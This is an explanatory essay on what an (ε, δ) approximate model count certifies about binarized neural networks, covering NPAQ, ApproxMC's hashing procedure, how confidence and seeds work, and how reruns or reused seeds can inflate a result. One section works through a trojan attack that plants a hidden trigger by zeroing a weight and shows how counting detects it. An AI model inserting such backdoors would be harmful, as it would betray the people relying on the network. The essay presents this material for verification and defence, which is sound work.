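# What an (ε, δ) Approximate Model Count Certifies About a Neural Network

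## The question a count answers and the promise attached to it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set. Unlike ordinary testing, which checks only some inputs, it can cover sets too large for a computer to try one input at a time. The result is usually a yes or a no. For binarized neural networks, whose weights and signals take only two values, researchers can also estimate how many inputs make the network misbehave. The estimate comes with a guarantee in which ε (epsilon) sets the tolerated error and δ (delta) limits the chance of a larger one.

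### Whether a violation exists, and how many

The yes-or-no question is still the standard one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes it as a search for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the network breaks the required rule. If the program proves that none exists, the rule holds for every allowed input. Otherwise, the program returns the counterexample it found.

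A search for an input that violates a requirement usually finds one in a trained network. Local robustness, for example, requires a network to keep its answer when someone alters an input slightly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) remark in *BDD4BNN* that an input breaking this requirement "almost surely exists", which makes it less meaningful to learn only that there is one. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) worked with 960 robustness questions about small image classifiers, and only 125 had no violating input. An engineer who compared those classifiers by existence alone would get the same answer in the other 835 cases.

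*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the counting tool NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), traces the need for a count to the randomness of training. This randomness makes a few bad inputs unsurprising, and designers normally claim only that a system behaves well with high probability. Checking such a claim requires knowing how many inputs are bad. Where a single failure is unacceptable, the right question is still whether any bad input exists, and a count adds little to the answer.

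### From a network to a formula

A binarized neural network (BNN) has weights of +1 or −1, and each of its neurons outputs one bit. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. Engineers use BNNs on small devices because one-bit arithmetic is fast and takes little memory. Each neuron can be written as a logical statement of the form "at least k of these conditions hold", which is the property that matters for verification.

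Baluta and colleagues work through one such neuron. It has three inputs with weight +1 and a constant of −2.0, followed by batch normalization, a rescaling step with decimal parameters left over from training. The neuron outputs 1 when

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.0 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2.0 ≥ 0,

which rearranges to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Here each x is +1 or −1. Replacing each by a bit b, with x = 2b − 1, gives b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of bits is a whole number, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1. The decimals have gone and the rounding has cost nothing.

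A property is a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. In what follows it usually describes a failure, so that each input meeting it is a violating input. Misclassification within k flipped pixels is the standard example. Start from an image x_b to which the network gives the label y_b. An input x meets the property if it differs from x_b in at most k pixels and the network gives it some other label. Joining network f and property P produces a single formula,

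φ(x, y) = (y = f(x)) ∧ P(x, y),

where ∧ means "and". The input fixes the output, so each violating input corresponds to exactly one way of making φ true.

The model count of a formula is the number of assignments that satisfy it ("model" in the logical sense, not the machine-learning one). *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives a two-variable example: (p or not q) and (q or not p). This formula is true exactly when p and q are both true or both false, so its model count is 2.

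Translating φ into the clause format that satisfiability (SAT) solvers read adds helper variables, which can inflate the count. Baluta and colleagues show this with the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, which only x₁ = x₃ = 1 satisfies. Their encoding passes the two bits through a small sorting gate with outputs y₁ and y₂, and requires y₂ = 1. The clauses don't fix y₁, so a naive count includes two solutions, one with y₁ = 0 and one with y₁ = 1, although they describe the same input. A projected count avoids this by counting only the distinct settings of the input bits among the solutions, which gives the correct answer of 1 here.

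### A three-input network by hand

NPAQ's paper includes a network small enough to check with a pencil. It has three input bits, five hidden neurons v₁ to v₅, and one output bit that equals 1 only if all five neurons output 1. Writing ¬x for the opposite of bit x, the neurons output 1 under these conditions:

- v₁: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2
- v₂: x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₃: ¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₄: x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1
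- v₅: ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

(In their preprint, Baluta and colleagues print a different v₅ beside the original network, and it does not reproduce their own truth table. The v₅ above, which they list for the altered versions, does.)

Now suppose an attacker wants a trojan, a hidden trigger that steers the network to an output of the attacker's choosing. The trigger is x₃ = 1 and the target output is 0. The attacker removes x₂ from the first neuron by setting its weight to zero, a value that a strictly binarized network could not hold but that keeps the arithmetic short. The condition for v₁ becomes x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. Four inputs carry the trigger:

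| Input x₁x₂x₃ | Neurons at 0 before | Output before | Neurons at 0 after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | v₁, v₄ | 0 | v₁, v₄ | 0 |
| 011 | none | 1 | v₁ | 0 |
| 101 | none | 1 | none | 1 |
| 111 | none | 1 | none | 1 |

Before the tampering, the network maps one trigger input to the target output, and afterwards it maps two. A check for whether any such input exists returns yes both times, so it misses the change.

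The paper also describes a clumsier attack that fixes v₂, v₃ and v₄ at 1. It achieves nothing, and the count stays at 1, because every input that would have switched off one of those neurons also switches off v₁. Comparing parameters would have flagged it as the larger attack because it alters more of the network.

### The violation fraction and its denominator

The violation fraction is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs the specification allows. In the toy network, the untampered count of 1 is 25% of the four trigger inputs, or 12.5% of all eight inputs. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which set of inputs it refers to.

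Published figures need the same care, because a percentage's denominator can change from one row to the next in a way that only checking the arithmetic will show. Baluta and colleagues shrank images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, so that each image is 100 bits. For one network they report an average of 561 misclassified images within two flipped pixels, or 11.10%. The denominator is the 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 images within two flips of the original, not all 2^100 images. Their next row, for three flips, gives 26,631 images and 16.47%, which matches a denominator of the 161,700 images at exactly three flips, not the 166,751 within three.

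Invalid inputs cause a different problem. To study fairness, Baluta and colleagues trained networks on the Adult dataset to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They encode each record in 66 bits. Race has five categories and takes three bits, but three bits can form eight patterns, so three patterns match no category. The encoding has to exclude these, or the count will include invalid records. The tool's project page, *NPAQ*, lists four features with such exclusions: marital status keeps 7 of 8 patterns, occupation 15 of 16, relationship 6 of 8 and race 5 of 8. Together, these exclusions leave about 38% of the 2^66 bit patterns. Dividing a count of violations among valid records by 2^66 would therefore understate the violation fraction by a factor of about 2.6.

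The size of the allowed set is sometimes unknown in advance. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues faced this problem in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, where they measured how often simple rules correctly explain a BNN's predictions. They wrote the set of valid inputs as a formula too, and divided one count by the other. An estimated denominator has its own error, so anyone reporting such a fraction should state both counts.

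### The promise

An exact count would need no promise, and it is feasible for some networks. The BDD4BNN tool of Zhang and colleagues turns a BNN with up to 200 hidden neurons into a decision diagram and uses it to compute the exact count. But Baluta and colleagues proved that, in general, counting violations of a BNN is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which has no known efficient method. With the networks written as ordinary clauses, Yang and colleagues got answers to 424 of the 960 robustness questions from an exact counter and to 770 from ApproxMC, an approximate counter that randomly divides the solutions into small parts and counts one of them.

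NPAQ translates a BNN and a property into clauses and passes them to ApproxMC. Baluta and colleagues present it as the first framework to give neural networks a guarantee of this kind, though Narodytska and colleagues applied the same counter to BNNs at about the same time. Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 1,056 formulas built from 84 networks with between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters. It finished 97.1% of the formulas within the limit of 24 hours each. It has since been overtaken by a version of ApproxMC that handles BNN neurons without translating them into clauses, which Yang and colleagues used to answer 868 of the 960 questions.

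The promise attached to all these approximate counts is

Pr[ |R| / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · |R| ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the set of violating inputs, and |R| is their true number. It is fixed and unknown.
- c is the number that the counter returns. It can differ from run to run.
- ε, the tolerance, sets the error factor. At ε = 0.8 the estimate should be no more than 1.8 times too high or 1.8 times too low.
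- δ, the failure probability, is an upper limit on the chance that c falls outside that range.
- Pr is a probability over the counter's own random choices. The network and its inputs contribute no randomness.

Tools often call δ the "confidence" parameter, which can mislead because a smaller δ means higher confidence. Setting δ = 0.2 gives at least 80% confidence. Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default.

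I will use one invented example from here on. A network takes 100 input bits, as the shrunken MNIST classifiers do, and the specification allows all 2^100 inputs. The network violates the property on exactly 2^40 of them, about 1.1 trillion, so the violation fraction is 2^40 / 2^100 = 2^−60, or a little under one in a billion billion. At the default settings, a run of the counter has at least an 80% chance of returning a number between about 611 billion and 1.98 trillion.

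The promise applies to one network, one property and one finite set of inputs. Further training produces a different network, which needs a new count. For one network that Baluta and colleagues retrained to resist altered images, the average number of misclassified images within two flips was 942 after one pass through the training data and 776 after five. Changing k, the maximum number of flips, from two to three also requires a new count.

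The count gives every input in that set equal weight. Baluta and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming a uniform distribution over inputs, and they leave counting with unequal weights to future work. Inputs in actual use are not uniformly distributed. Most of the 2^100 possible black-and-white images look like static, and a digit reader in a post office will never receive them. The promise therefore does not cover how often the network will fail in service, and that rate can be far from the rate over all possible inputs. In one of the trojan experiments, the trigger worked on 77.70% of the test images that carried it, but by NPAQ's estimate on only 0.19% of all possible images carrying it.

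## How the counter arrives at its number

ApproxMC lists the violating inputs in one random part of the input set and multiplies their number by the number of parts. The running example has about 1.1 trillion violating inputs, of which a run at the default settings lists a few thousand at most. Yang and colleagues summarize the method as n · 2^m, where m is the number of random conditions that the counter has added to the formula and n is the number of solutions that remain.

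### Listing up to the threshold

A run starts by listing violating inputs one at a time, without any randomness. A SAT solver searches for a solution to the formula. If it finds one, the counter adds that setting of the input bits to the list, adds a clause to the formula that excludes it, and runs the solver again. Listing ends when the solver proves that no solution is left or when the list reaches a threshold length that depends only on ε. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) describes a version of ApproxMC that lets a separate program check its runs. This version's threshold is 73 at ε = 0.8.

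If the solver runs out of solutions after finding 72 or fewer, the counter reports how many it found and stops. In the running example, the solver finds a 73rd violating input, and 1.1 trillion more remain. The run has so far established only that there are at least 73, so the counter begins the random part of the procedure.

### Halving the set with parity conditions

An XOR constraint consists of a random subset of the input bits and a random target bit. An input satisfies the constraint if the chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s and the target is 1, or an even number and the target is 0. Each input bit has a 50% chance of being in the subset, so a typical constraint for a network with 100 input bits involves about 50 of them.

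The tampered three-input network from the previous section maps two trigger inputs, 001 and 011, to the attacker's output. Three bits have eight subsets, and each subset can have either of two targets, so there are 16 possible constraints. The two inputs differ only in x₂, so each of the eight constraints that involve x₂ keeps exactly one of them. Of the other eight constraints, four keep both inputs and four keep neither. On average, a constraint therefore keeps (8 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 16 = 1 input, which is half of the two.

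The same tally shows that each input survives with probability 1/2 and both survive with probability 4/16 = 1/4, as if the counter had flipped a separate coin for each. This is true of any two different inputs, however similar. The guarantee depends on this independence. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* explains that ApproxMC needs it only for pairs of inputs, and that random XOR constraints provide it.

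Parity over a random half of the bits separates similar inputs as readily as dissimilar ones. Fixing some of the pixels would be a simpler way to cut the inputs into equal parts, and fixing 34 pixels of a 100-pixel image also gives 2^34 parts, but violating inputs may resemble one another and so be spread unevenly among them. If every violating input had a white top-left pixel, any part in which that pixel is black would contain none, and a counter that chose such a part would return 0.

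The constraints involve only input bits, not the encoding's helper variables. Solutions that differ only in helper variables therefore satisfy the same constraints, and the counter lists their shared input once.

For the original ApproxMC, presented in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) downloaded a file of random bits that a website had generated from radioactive decay. Their proof assumes that the bits are independent and evenly distributed, and they left tests with other generators to later work.

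### Finding the right number of constraints

The inputs that satisfy all m current constraints form a cell. There are 2^m possible cells, one for each combination of target bits, and every input belongs to exactly one. The random targets pick one cell, and the number of solutions in it is, on average, the true count divided by 2^m.

In the running example, 33 constraints leave about 2^40 / 2^33 = 128 violating inputs in the cell, 34 leave about 64, and 35 leave about 32. The counter looks for the smallest number of constraints, m, that leaves fewer than the threshold of 73, so it normally stops at 34. If the cell with 34 constraints happens to hold 73 or more, the counter moves on to 35.

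Taking the smallest m keeps as many solutions in the cell as the threshold allows, which makes the estimate steadier. If a cell has 64 solutions, eight more or fewer change the estimate by an eighth, whereas if it has two, a single extra solution changes the estimate by half.

The 2013 version tried m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, drawing a fresh set of constraints each time. The cell for 20 constraints was unrelated to the cell for 19 and could contain more solutions, so skipping values of m was risky. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2016), in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference*, instead drew one list of constraints at the start of each round, 99 of them for 100 input bits, and always used the first m. Each cell now lies inside the one before it, so the number of solutions can't rise as m grows. It therefore crosses the threshold only once, and the search can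 skip values of m to find that point.

On the running example, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi's search would first test 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 constraints. The cell for 64 is almost certainly empty, so the search then repeatedly halves the gap, testing 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33. This takes 13 tests, compared with 34 for the step-by-step method. Later rounds start from the m that the previous round found and usually finish in two or three tests. The reduction matters because each test can take up to 73 calls to the solver, and those calls account for most of the running time. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi measured a speed-up of one to two orders of magnitude.

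A cell with 34 constraints still contains 2^66 inputs, about 74 billion billion. The solver uses logical deduction to find the 64 or so that satisfy both the formula and the constraints, without trying every input in the cell. A violation fraction of 2^−60 is therefore no obstacle in itself.

### Multiplying back and taking the median

Suppose that in the first round 34 constraints leave 61 violating inputs. The estimate is 61 × 2^34, or about 1.05 trillion, which is 5% too low. In another round, the cell for 34 constraints reaches the threshold and the cell for 35 has 38 violating inputs, so the estimate is 38 × 2^35, or about 1.31 trillion, which is 19% too high.

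At the default settings, the certified version runs nine rounds, each with its own constraints. Sorted by size, the nine estimates might be 0.89, 1.00, 1.05, 1.07, 1.12, 1.13, 1.15, 1.20 and 1.31 trillion. The counter returns the median, 1.12 trillion. The median can be far off only if at least five rounds are far off in the same direction.

The value returned here is 65 × 2^34 = 1,116,691,496,960. It is based only on the finding that 34 constraints left 65 solutions in one cell, so its 13 digits don't mean that it is exact. In a publication, it would be better to write it as 65 × 2^34 or round it to 1.1 trillion.

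A single round is often accurate on its own. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) tests ApproxMC's core routine, which performs one round, on benchmark formulas with known counts. The test calls the routine nine times on each formula, with a limit of 30 seconds per call. For ten of the formulas, which have between roughly 1,500 and 2^103 solutions, 89 of the 90 calls finished in time and returned a count within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count.

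For another four formulas, no call finished. One of these has 2^50 solutions, while a formula with 2^100 solutions took less than half a second per call. The time a call takes depends on how hard it is for the solver to search a cell, and a huge count does not by itself make that search hard. Long XOR constraints are a well-known source of difficulty for SAT solvers.

### A run small enough to check

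Take a formula with exactly 180 solutions, few enough to list in full, so that the estimate is easy to check.

The threshold is 73, so the first listing stops without an answer. One constraint should leave about 90 solutions, still too many, and two should leave about 45. Suppose that in the first of nine rounds the counter uses two constraints (m = 2) and finds 51 solutions in the cell. That round's estimate is 51 × 4 = 204, which is 13% too high. If the median round has 46 solutions under two constraints, the counter reports 46 × 4 = 184.

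The guarantee at ε = 0.8 allows any estimate from 100 to 324, so an error of 2% is far below the limit. Errors on real test problems can be about that small. In 2013 Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi compared estimates with exact counts for 95 problems, and all 95 estimates fell within the guaranteed factor of 1.75. The errors on all the problems added up to 3.3% of the total count. These results are for particular formulas, so someone with a new network and no exact count can rely only on the guaranteed factor.

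### Small counts and a reported zero

When a formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, the counter stops after its first listing and returns the exact count. It has drawn no random constraints, so there is no chance of error for δ to bound, and ε only sets the threshold. For example, if a network has 17 violating inputs and the threshold is higher, every run returns 17. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* includes this behavior in its formal definition of the algorithm, which returns the exact count with certainty in such cases.

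A count of zero is also exact. If the solver's first search proves that the formula has no solution, the counter reports 0. This is the same proof a yes-or-no verifier would give that no violating input exists, and it is as reliable as the solver. The 80% confidence level of a run with δ = 0.2 does not apply to it. A single violating input among 2^100 would have made the count 1, so a count of 0 does not mean "too rare to detect".

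Such zeros occur with real networks. Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes 125 robustness questions that have no violating input, and their BNN solver proved this directly for all 125 within a limit of 500 seconds each. CaDiCaL, a leading general-purpose SAT solver, worked on the networks translated into clauses and finished 77. The other 48 runs hit the time limit, and a run that times out proves nothing, so it should not be recorded as a zero.

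A count of 0 can also result from an encoding error that makes the conditions contradict one another, so that no assignment satisfies them for any network. A quick check is to count the allowed inputs without the network. If that count is also 0, the error is in the specification.

However, a reported number below 73 is not always exact. For example, if a network has 80 violating inputs, the first listing reaches the threshold, and one constraint leaves about 40. A round that finds 33 in the cell then gives an estimate of 66. If the median were also 66, the reported number would look like an exact count, but it would be an estimate within the tolerance allowed by ε = 0.8.

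The count is exact if the counter used no XOR constraints. Yang and colleagues' counter records the number of constraints in its certificates, and anyone reporting a small count should also state that number.

Even a zero could in principle come from the random part of the procedure. In the 2016 algorithm, one more constraint might remove every solution in a cell, making that round's estimate 0. The median would be 0 only if this happened in at least five of the nine rounds, which is extremely unlikely, and δ covers that case like any other bad estimate. The 2013 version discards empty cells, and the rounding step added in 2023 replaces their zero counts with a positive number, so in those versions a reported 0 can come only from the first listing.

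### From an oracle to a working tool

Counting by hashing, which means scattering solutions at random over a known number of cells, predates any program that could use it. Stockmeyer (1983), in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting*, showed how to approximate a count with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers hard logical questions in one step. In the 2000s, SAT solvers became good enough to stand in for the oracle. The hashing-based counters of that decade gave only an upper or a lower bound. In 2013, ApproxMC became the first to give the full (ε, δ) guarantee on formulas with tens of thousands of variables.

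After the faster search of 2016, versions 3 and 4 improved the way the solver handles clauses and XOR constraints together. The core of the algorithm stayed the same until *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) added the rounding step, which later papers call ApproxMC6. At ε = 0.8, it raises any cell count below about 35 to 35 before multiplying. In the running example, a cell with 32 solutions under 35 constraints would count as 35, and the estimate would be about 10% too high instead of exactly right. But each round's estimate is much less likely to fall below the promised range, so the same δ requires fewer rounds. On 1,890 test formulas, the new version solved 204 more than its predecessor and ran about four times as fast.

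Two more recent changes were also meant to make the counter faster. In *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025) kept the algorithm but searched for better values of the threshold and the rounding floor, which made it 1.65 to 2.46 times faster than ApproxMC6. ApproxMC7, described in *Towards Realtime Approximate Counting*, makes 14 times fewer solver calls, but only for coarse estimates. Lei and colleagues didn't use it as their baseline because it accepts only values of ε above 1, which rules out the usual 0.8. Yang and colleagues' BNN version changes only the solver, not the counting procedure.

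Some counters that use hashing have no proven guarantee. In their survey of counting methods, Zhang and colleagues describe STAC, which makes only one solver query for each set of random constraints. Its (ε, δ)-style bounds held up well in experiments, but nobody had proved them when the survey appeared in 2020. A reader who sees ε and δ in a report therefore needs to know which program and version produced the count.

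## Where the confidence comes from

The 80% confidence at the default δ = 0.2 comes entirely from the random draw of XOR constraints. For a network with 100 input bits, each constraint uses 101 random bits, one for each input bit and one for the target. A full run of the certified version has nine rounds of 99 constraints, so it uses 9 × 99 × 101 = 89,991 random bits. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, an outside source supplies all of these bits before the counter starts, and for a given formula they determine the count.

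The promise is therefore a statement about the 2^89,991 strings of that length, all equally likely. In the running example, at least 80% of them produce a count in the promised range, and the rest may produce any count. The network, the property and the 2^40 violating inputs are the same for every string.

### Every formula, most coin flips

Tan and Yang (2025), in *Approximate Model Counting*, wrote the guarantee as a theorem and proved it in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Write F for the formula, r for the string of random bits and c(F, r) for the count that results. For ε up to 1, the theorem has this form:

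for every F: Pr over r [ c(F, r) is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count of F ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The formula is fixed before the algorithm draws its random bits, and the probability is over those bits. The theorem assumes nothing about how typical the network is or how its violating inputs are arranged. The full guarantee holds even for a network built to be hard to count, provided it was built before the bits were drawn.

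Reversing the order gives a much stronger but false statement, that most strings work for all formulas at once. For almost any string of random bits, we can take the first constraint from each of five of the nine rounds and write a formula whose solutions are exactly the inputs that break all five. This formula has 2^95 solutions, about 40 billion billion billion. But in each of those five rounds, the first constraint removes every solution, so the round stops with an estimate of 0. Since five of the nine estimates are 0, the median is also 0.

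Such a formula can also describe a network. To prove that counting violations is hard, Baluta and colleagues showed how to turn any formula in clause form into a BNN and a property with the same count. This example is consistent with the theorem because the formula depends on the string. If the formula is written first, a string that fits it so badly is extremely unlikely.

### Other figures that go by the name of confidence

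One of Baluta and colleagues' digit classifiers labels 76% of its test images correctly. A 95% confidence interval around that figure would show how much it might change with a different set of test images, since the randomness comes from which images were collected. A counter uses no data, so the choice of test set doesn't affect its result.

Papers on model counting often call the (ε, δ) promise a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". The term comes from learning theory, where a program learns a classifier from random training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. That guarantee can fail if the training sample is unrepresentative. In model counting, ε instead sets the factor by which the count may be off, and training is over before the counter starts,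 so a PAC count is as reliable for a badly trained network as for a well-trained one.

Monte Carlo sampling is closer to counting, because the tester supplies the randomness. The tester randomly chooses which inputs to run through the network and learns about violations only from those inputs. The method can carry a valid guarantee, although *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) warns that many tools based on random simulation produce incorrect results more often than they claim. When violations are as rare as one in 2^60, any sample of practical size will almost certainly contain none.

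The counter chooses a cell at random, and the solver then finds every violating input in it, so there is no sampling error within the cell. The estimate can still be wrong if the cell contains far more or far fewer violating inputs than the average cell.

### How often a single round fails

In the running example, a cell with 34 constraints has 64 violating inputs on average. Any two inputs land in the cell independently, which is enough for the variances of the individual inputs to add up. The total variance is at most 64, so the standard deviation is at most 8, and a cell with 56 or 72 violating inputs would be unremarkable.

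An estimate based on this cell is too low if the cell has fewer than 64 / 1.8, or about 36. Tan and Yang limit the chance of such a shortfall with a general inequality that needs only the average and the variance:

Pr[ the cell has at most β · μ solutions ] ≤ 1 / (1 + (1 − β)² · μ).

Here μ is the average number of solutions in the cell and β is a fraction below 1. With μ = 64 and β = 1/1.8, the bound is about 0.073.

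A round can also go wrong by stopping at some other number of constraints. The proof covers every possible failure with four events. In the running example they are:

| Event | Average number in the cell | Bound on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 32 constraints leave 72 or fewer | 256 | 1/62.5 ≈ 0.016 |
| 33 constraints leave 71 or fewer | 128 | 1/20.68 ≈ 0.048 |
| 34 constraints leave 35 or fewer | 64 | 1/10.84 ≈ 0.092 |
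| 35 constraints leave 17 or fewer, or 47 or more | 32 | 1/4.92 ≈ 0.203 |

If none of these events happens, the round stops at 33, 34 or 35 constraints with an estimate inside the promised range. The chance that at least one happens is at most 0.36, the sum of the four bounds. This step, called a union bound, is valid even when the events overlap or influence one another, because adding their probabilities never underestimates that chance.

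The bounds in the table assume the least favorable true count, because the counter has to fix the number of rounds while the true count is unknown. For exactly 2^40 violating inputs, the same inequalities give a total of about 0.28. The real failure rate may be lower still, because inequalities of this kind allow for much more irregular cells than random XOR constraints usually produce.

The first bound holds only for ε ≤ 1. The original hand-written proof omitted this condition, and work on the machine-checked version revealed the omission. Without the condition, Tan and Yang could prove only a bound of 1/10.84 for that event, which raises the total to 0.44. Their checker avoids the weaker bound by treating any ε above 1 as 1.

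### Why nine rounds are enough

A single round may fail 36% of the time, which is too often for δ = 0.2. The median of nine estimates falls outside the promised range only if at least five of them do. Each round has its own constraints, so the rounds fail independently, and the probability of five or more failures is at most

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.36^k · 0.64^(9−k) ≈ 0.19,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of nine. This is just below 0.2. With seven rounds, the median fails if four or more rounds do, and the same calculation gives about 0.22, which is just too high. The certified version chooses the number of rounds in this way, by increasing it until the calculated probability drops below δ.

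The median of the nine estimates is in range whenever at least five of them are. An average has no such guarantee, because the bound of 0.36 limits how often a round fails but not how far off a failed round can be. One estimate that is a thousand times too high would put the average out of range.

The calculation is also stricter than it needs to be. If three rounds come out too high and two too low, five rounds have failed, but the median is still one of the good estimates. Lei and colleagues describe how ApproxMC6 takes advantage of this by using separate bounds for estimates that are too low and too high, and picking the smallest odd number of rounds that satisfies δ.

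### After the run

The 80% confidence describes the counting procedure. At least 80% of the runs that the counter could have made on this formula return a number within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Once the counter has returned 1.12 trillion, nothing random is left, and that number is either within the range or outside it. Confidence intervals in statistics have the same interpretation.

The distinction matters in practice when someone knows more about the network. Suppose that, for another network with 100 input bits, neither the network nor the property depends on 41 of those bits. Changing these bits doesn't affect whether an input violates the property, so violating inputs come in groups of 2^41, and any count above zero is at least 2.2 trillion. If a run returns 1.12 trillion, the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 1.9. The run is certainly one of the failures, and claiming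 80% confidence in its result would be wrong. The counter's guarantee still holds, because it allows for some failures.

Without such knowledge, a reader can treat the count as the product of a method that fails at most one time in five. A certificate doesn't improve on this, because the checking program confirms that the counter used its random bits correctly, and a correct run passes even if those bits were unlucky. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* calls its approach "verification modulo randomness" for this reason.

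### The seed

In practice, the random bits come from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a starting number called the seed into a stream of bits. The same program with the same formula, settings and seed returns the same count every time, so matching results from two runs are evidence of accuracy only if the runs used different seeds.

Users may reuse a seed without noticing. PySAT, a Python toolkit for working with SAT solvers, includes a version of ApproxMC and sets its seed to 1 by default, so anyone who doesn't change that setting runs every count on the same stream of random numbers. The command-line program takes the seed as an option and prints the value it used in its log (Soos, Gocht and Meel, program instructions). Anyone who publishes a count should report the seed along with ε, δ and the version of the program.

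The confidence 1 − δ is a probability over the counter's random choices, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply when the seed is fixed at 1, because those choices are then fixed too. Using it anyway treats that seed's random stream as if it had just been drawn at random, which is reasonable as long as the stream didn't influence the choice of network or property. Drawing and recording a new seed for each count removes this doubt and takes little extra work.

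The value of δ is also worth checking, because users can easily get it backwards. Soos and colleagues' instructions describe delta as the probability that the count is within the tolerance, and give its default as 0.2. Taken literally, this would mean the count is within the tolerance only 20% of the time. Examples in PySAT's documentation set delta to 0.9 and 0.95, which permits failure in 90% and 95% of runs, although the values look like high confidence. The actual failure rate would be lower, since one round fails at most 36% of the time when ε ≤ 1. Under the certified version's rule, any δ above 0.36 leads to a single round, which gives 64% confidence. A user who wants 95% confidence should set δ = 0.05.

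### Reruns and networks chosen to fit

A developer who wants a low count could rerun the counter with new seeds until it produces one. Each run may fail with probability up to 0.2, so the chance of at least one failure in ten runs can be as high as 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A failure that makes the count too low would give the developer the result they want. The published result would not reveal the reruns, because the seed, settings and certificate of the chosen run would all be valid.

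Reruns are harmless if the developer fixes their number in advance and uses all the results. The median of three independent runs at δ = 0.2 is out of range only if at least two of the runs are. This happens with probability at most 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so the two extra runs nearly halve the bound on the failure probability.

Reusing a seed on different networks can lose the guarantee, just as rerunning can. Suppose a team trains 50 versions of a network, counts the violating inputs of each with seed 1, and publishes the version with the lowest count. That version may have few violating inputs, or the constraints from seed 1 may happen to miss many of them. The theorem doesn't cover the published count, because the choice of formula depends on the random bits. Recounting the chosen network with a fresh seed restores the guarantee. An outside auditor doing the count should draw the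 seed after the developer has handed over the network and both sides have agreed on the property.

The certified version protects against a dishonest counting program. Its theorem holds even if the program sees all the random bits and writes any certificate. For a given formula and string of random bits, only one count can pass the check, so the program can fail to produce a valid certificate but can't change the result. In each round, the certificate must show that m − 1 constraints leave at least 73 solutions and that m constraints leave a specific smaller number, and only one value of m satisfies both conditions.

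Using one seed for many formulas is less serious. If the seed played no part in choosing the formulas, each count keeps its own guarantee, but the errors are no longer independent. Two versions of a network that differ by a little extra training may share most of their violating inputs. With the same seed and the same order of input bits, the counter applies the same constraints to both versions, so a cell with too few violating inputs from one version will probably have too few from the other. Ten such counts may therefore agree and still all be wrong in the same direction.

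### Many counts at once

Baluta and colleagues' main robustness experiment combined four networks, 30 test images and four limits on the number of flipped pixels, giving 480 formulas. They counted each at δ = 0.2, so the guarantee allows up to 0.2 × 480 = 96 counts, on average, to fall outside the promised range. The true number is probably far smaller, given how accurate single rounds have been on formulas with known counts, but the guarantee alone doesn't establish that.

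The average of 96 failures holds whether or not the counts share a seed, because averages add even when errors are related. The number of failures would rarely be far above 96 if each formula had a fresh seed, but with one shared seed, all 480 counts could fail together 20% of the time, and none otherwise, without violating the guarantee.

Claiming that all 480 counts are in range requires a smaller δ for each count. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For the whole set to hold with probability 0.8, that sum must not exceed 0.2, so each count needs δ = 0.2 / 480, or about 0.00042. If fresh seeds made the counts independent, the δ for each could be only slightly larger, about 0.00046. *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang) reports that demanding applications make thousands of queries. For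 5,000 counts, each would need δ = 0.00004, which takes many more rounds per count.

An average over several counts also needs a smaller δ for each count. Baluta and colleagues publish the average number of misclassified images over the 30 test images. If all 30 counts are within a factor of 1.8, so is their average. For all 30 to be within that factor with probability 0.8, each count needs a δ of about 0.0067. At δ = 0.2, up to six of the 30 counts may be out of range on average, and a single huge overestimate could make up most of the published figure.

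The choice of the 30 images adds another source of randomness, which δ does not cover. Baluta and colleagues picked them at random from the test set, and another 30 would have given different averages even with exact counts. The same effect can confuse someone who runs NPAQ twice. Baluta, Shen and colleagues explain in the tool's instructions that its basic robustness command picks an MNIST image at random unless the user supplies one. Two runs may therefore count two different formulas, and their results can differ widely even if the counter makes no error.

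Counts below the threshold are exact, so they need none of the 0.2 total failure probability. Whether a formula has fewer than 73 solutions depends only on the formula, so random draws can't affect which counts are exempt. If 100 of the 480 formulas had fewer than 73 solutions, the other 380 would each need a δ of about 0.0005.

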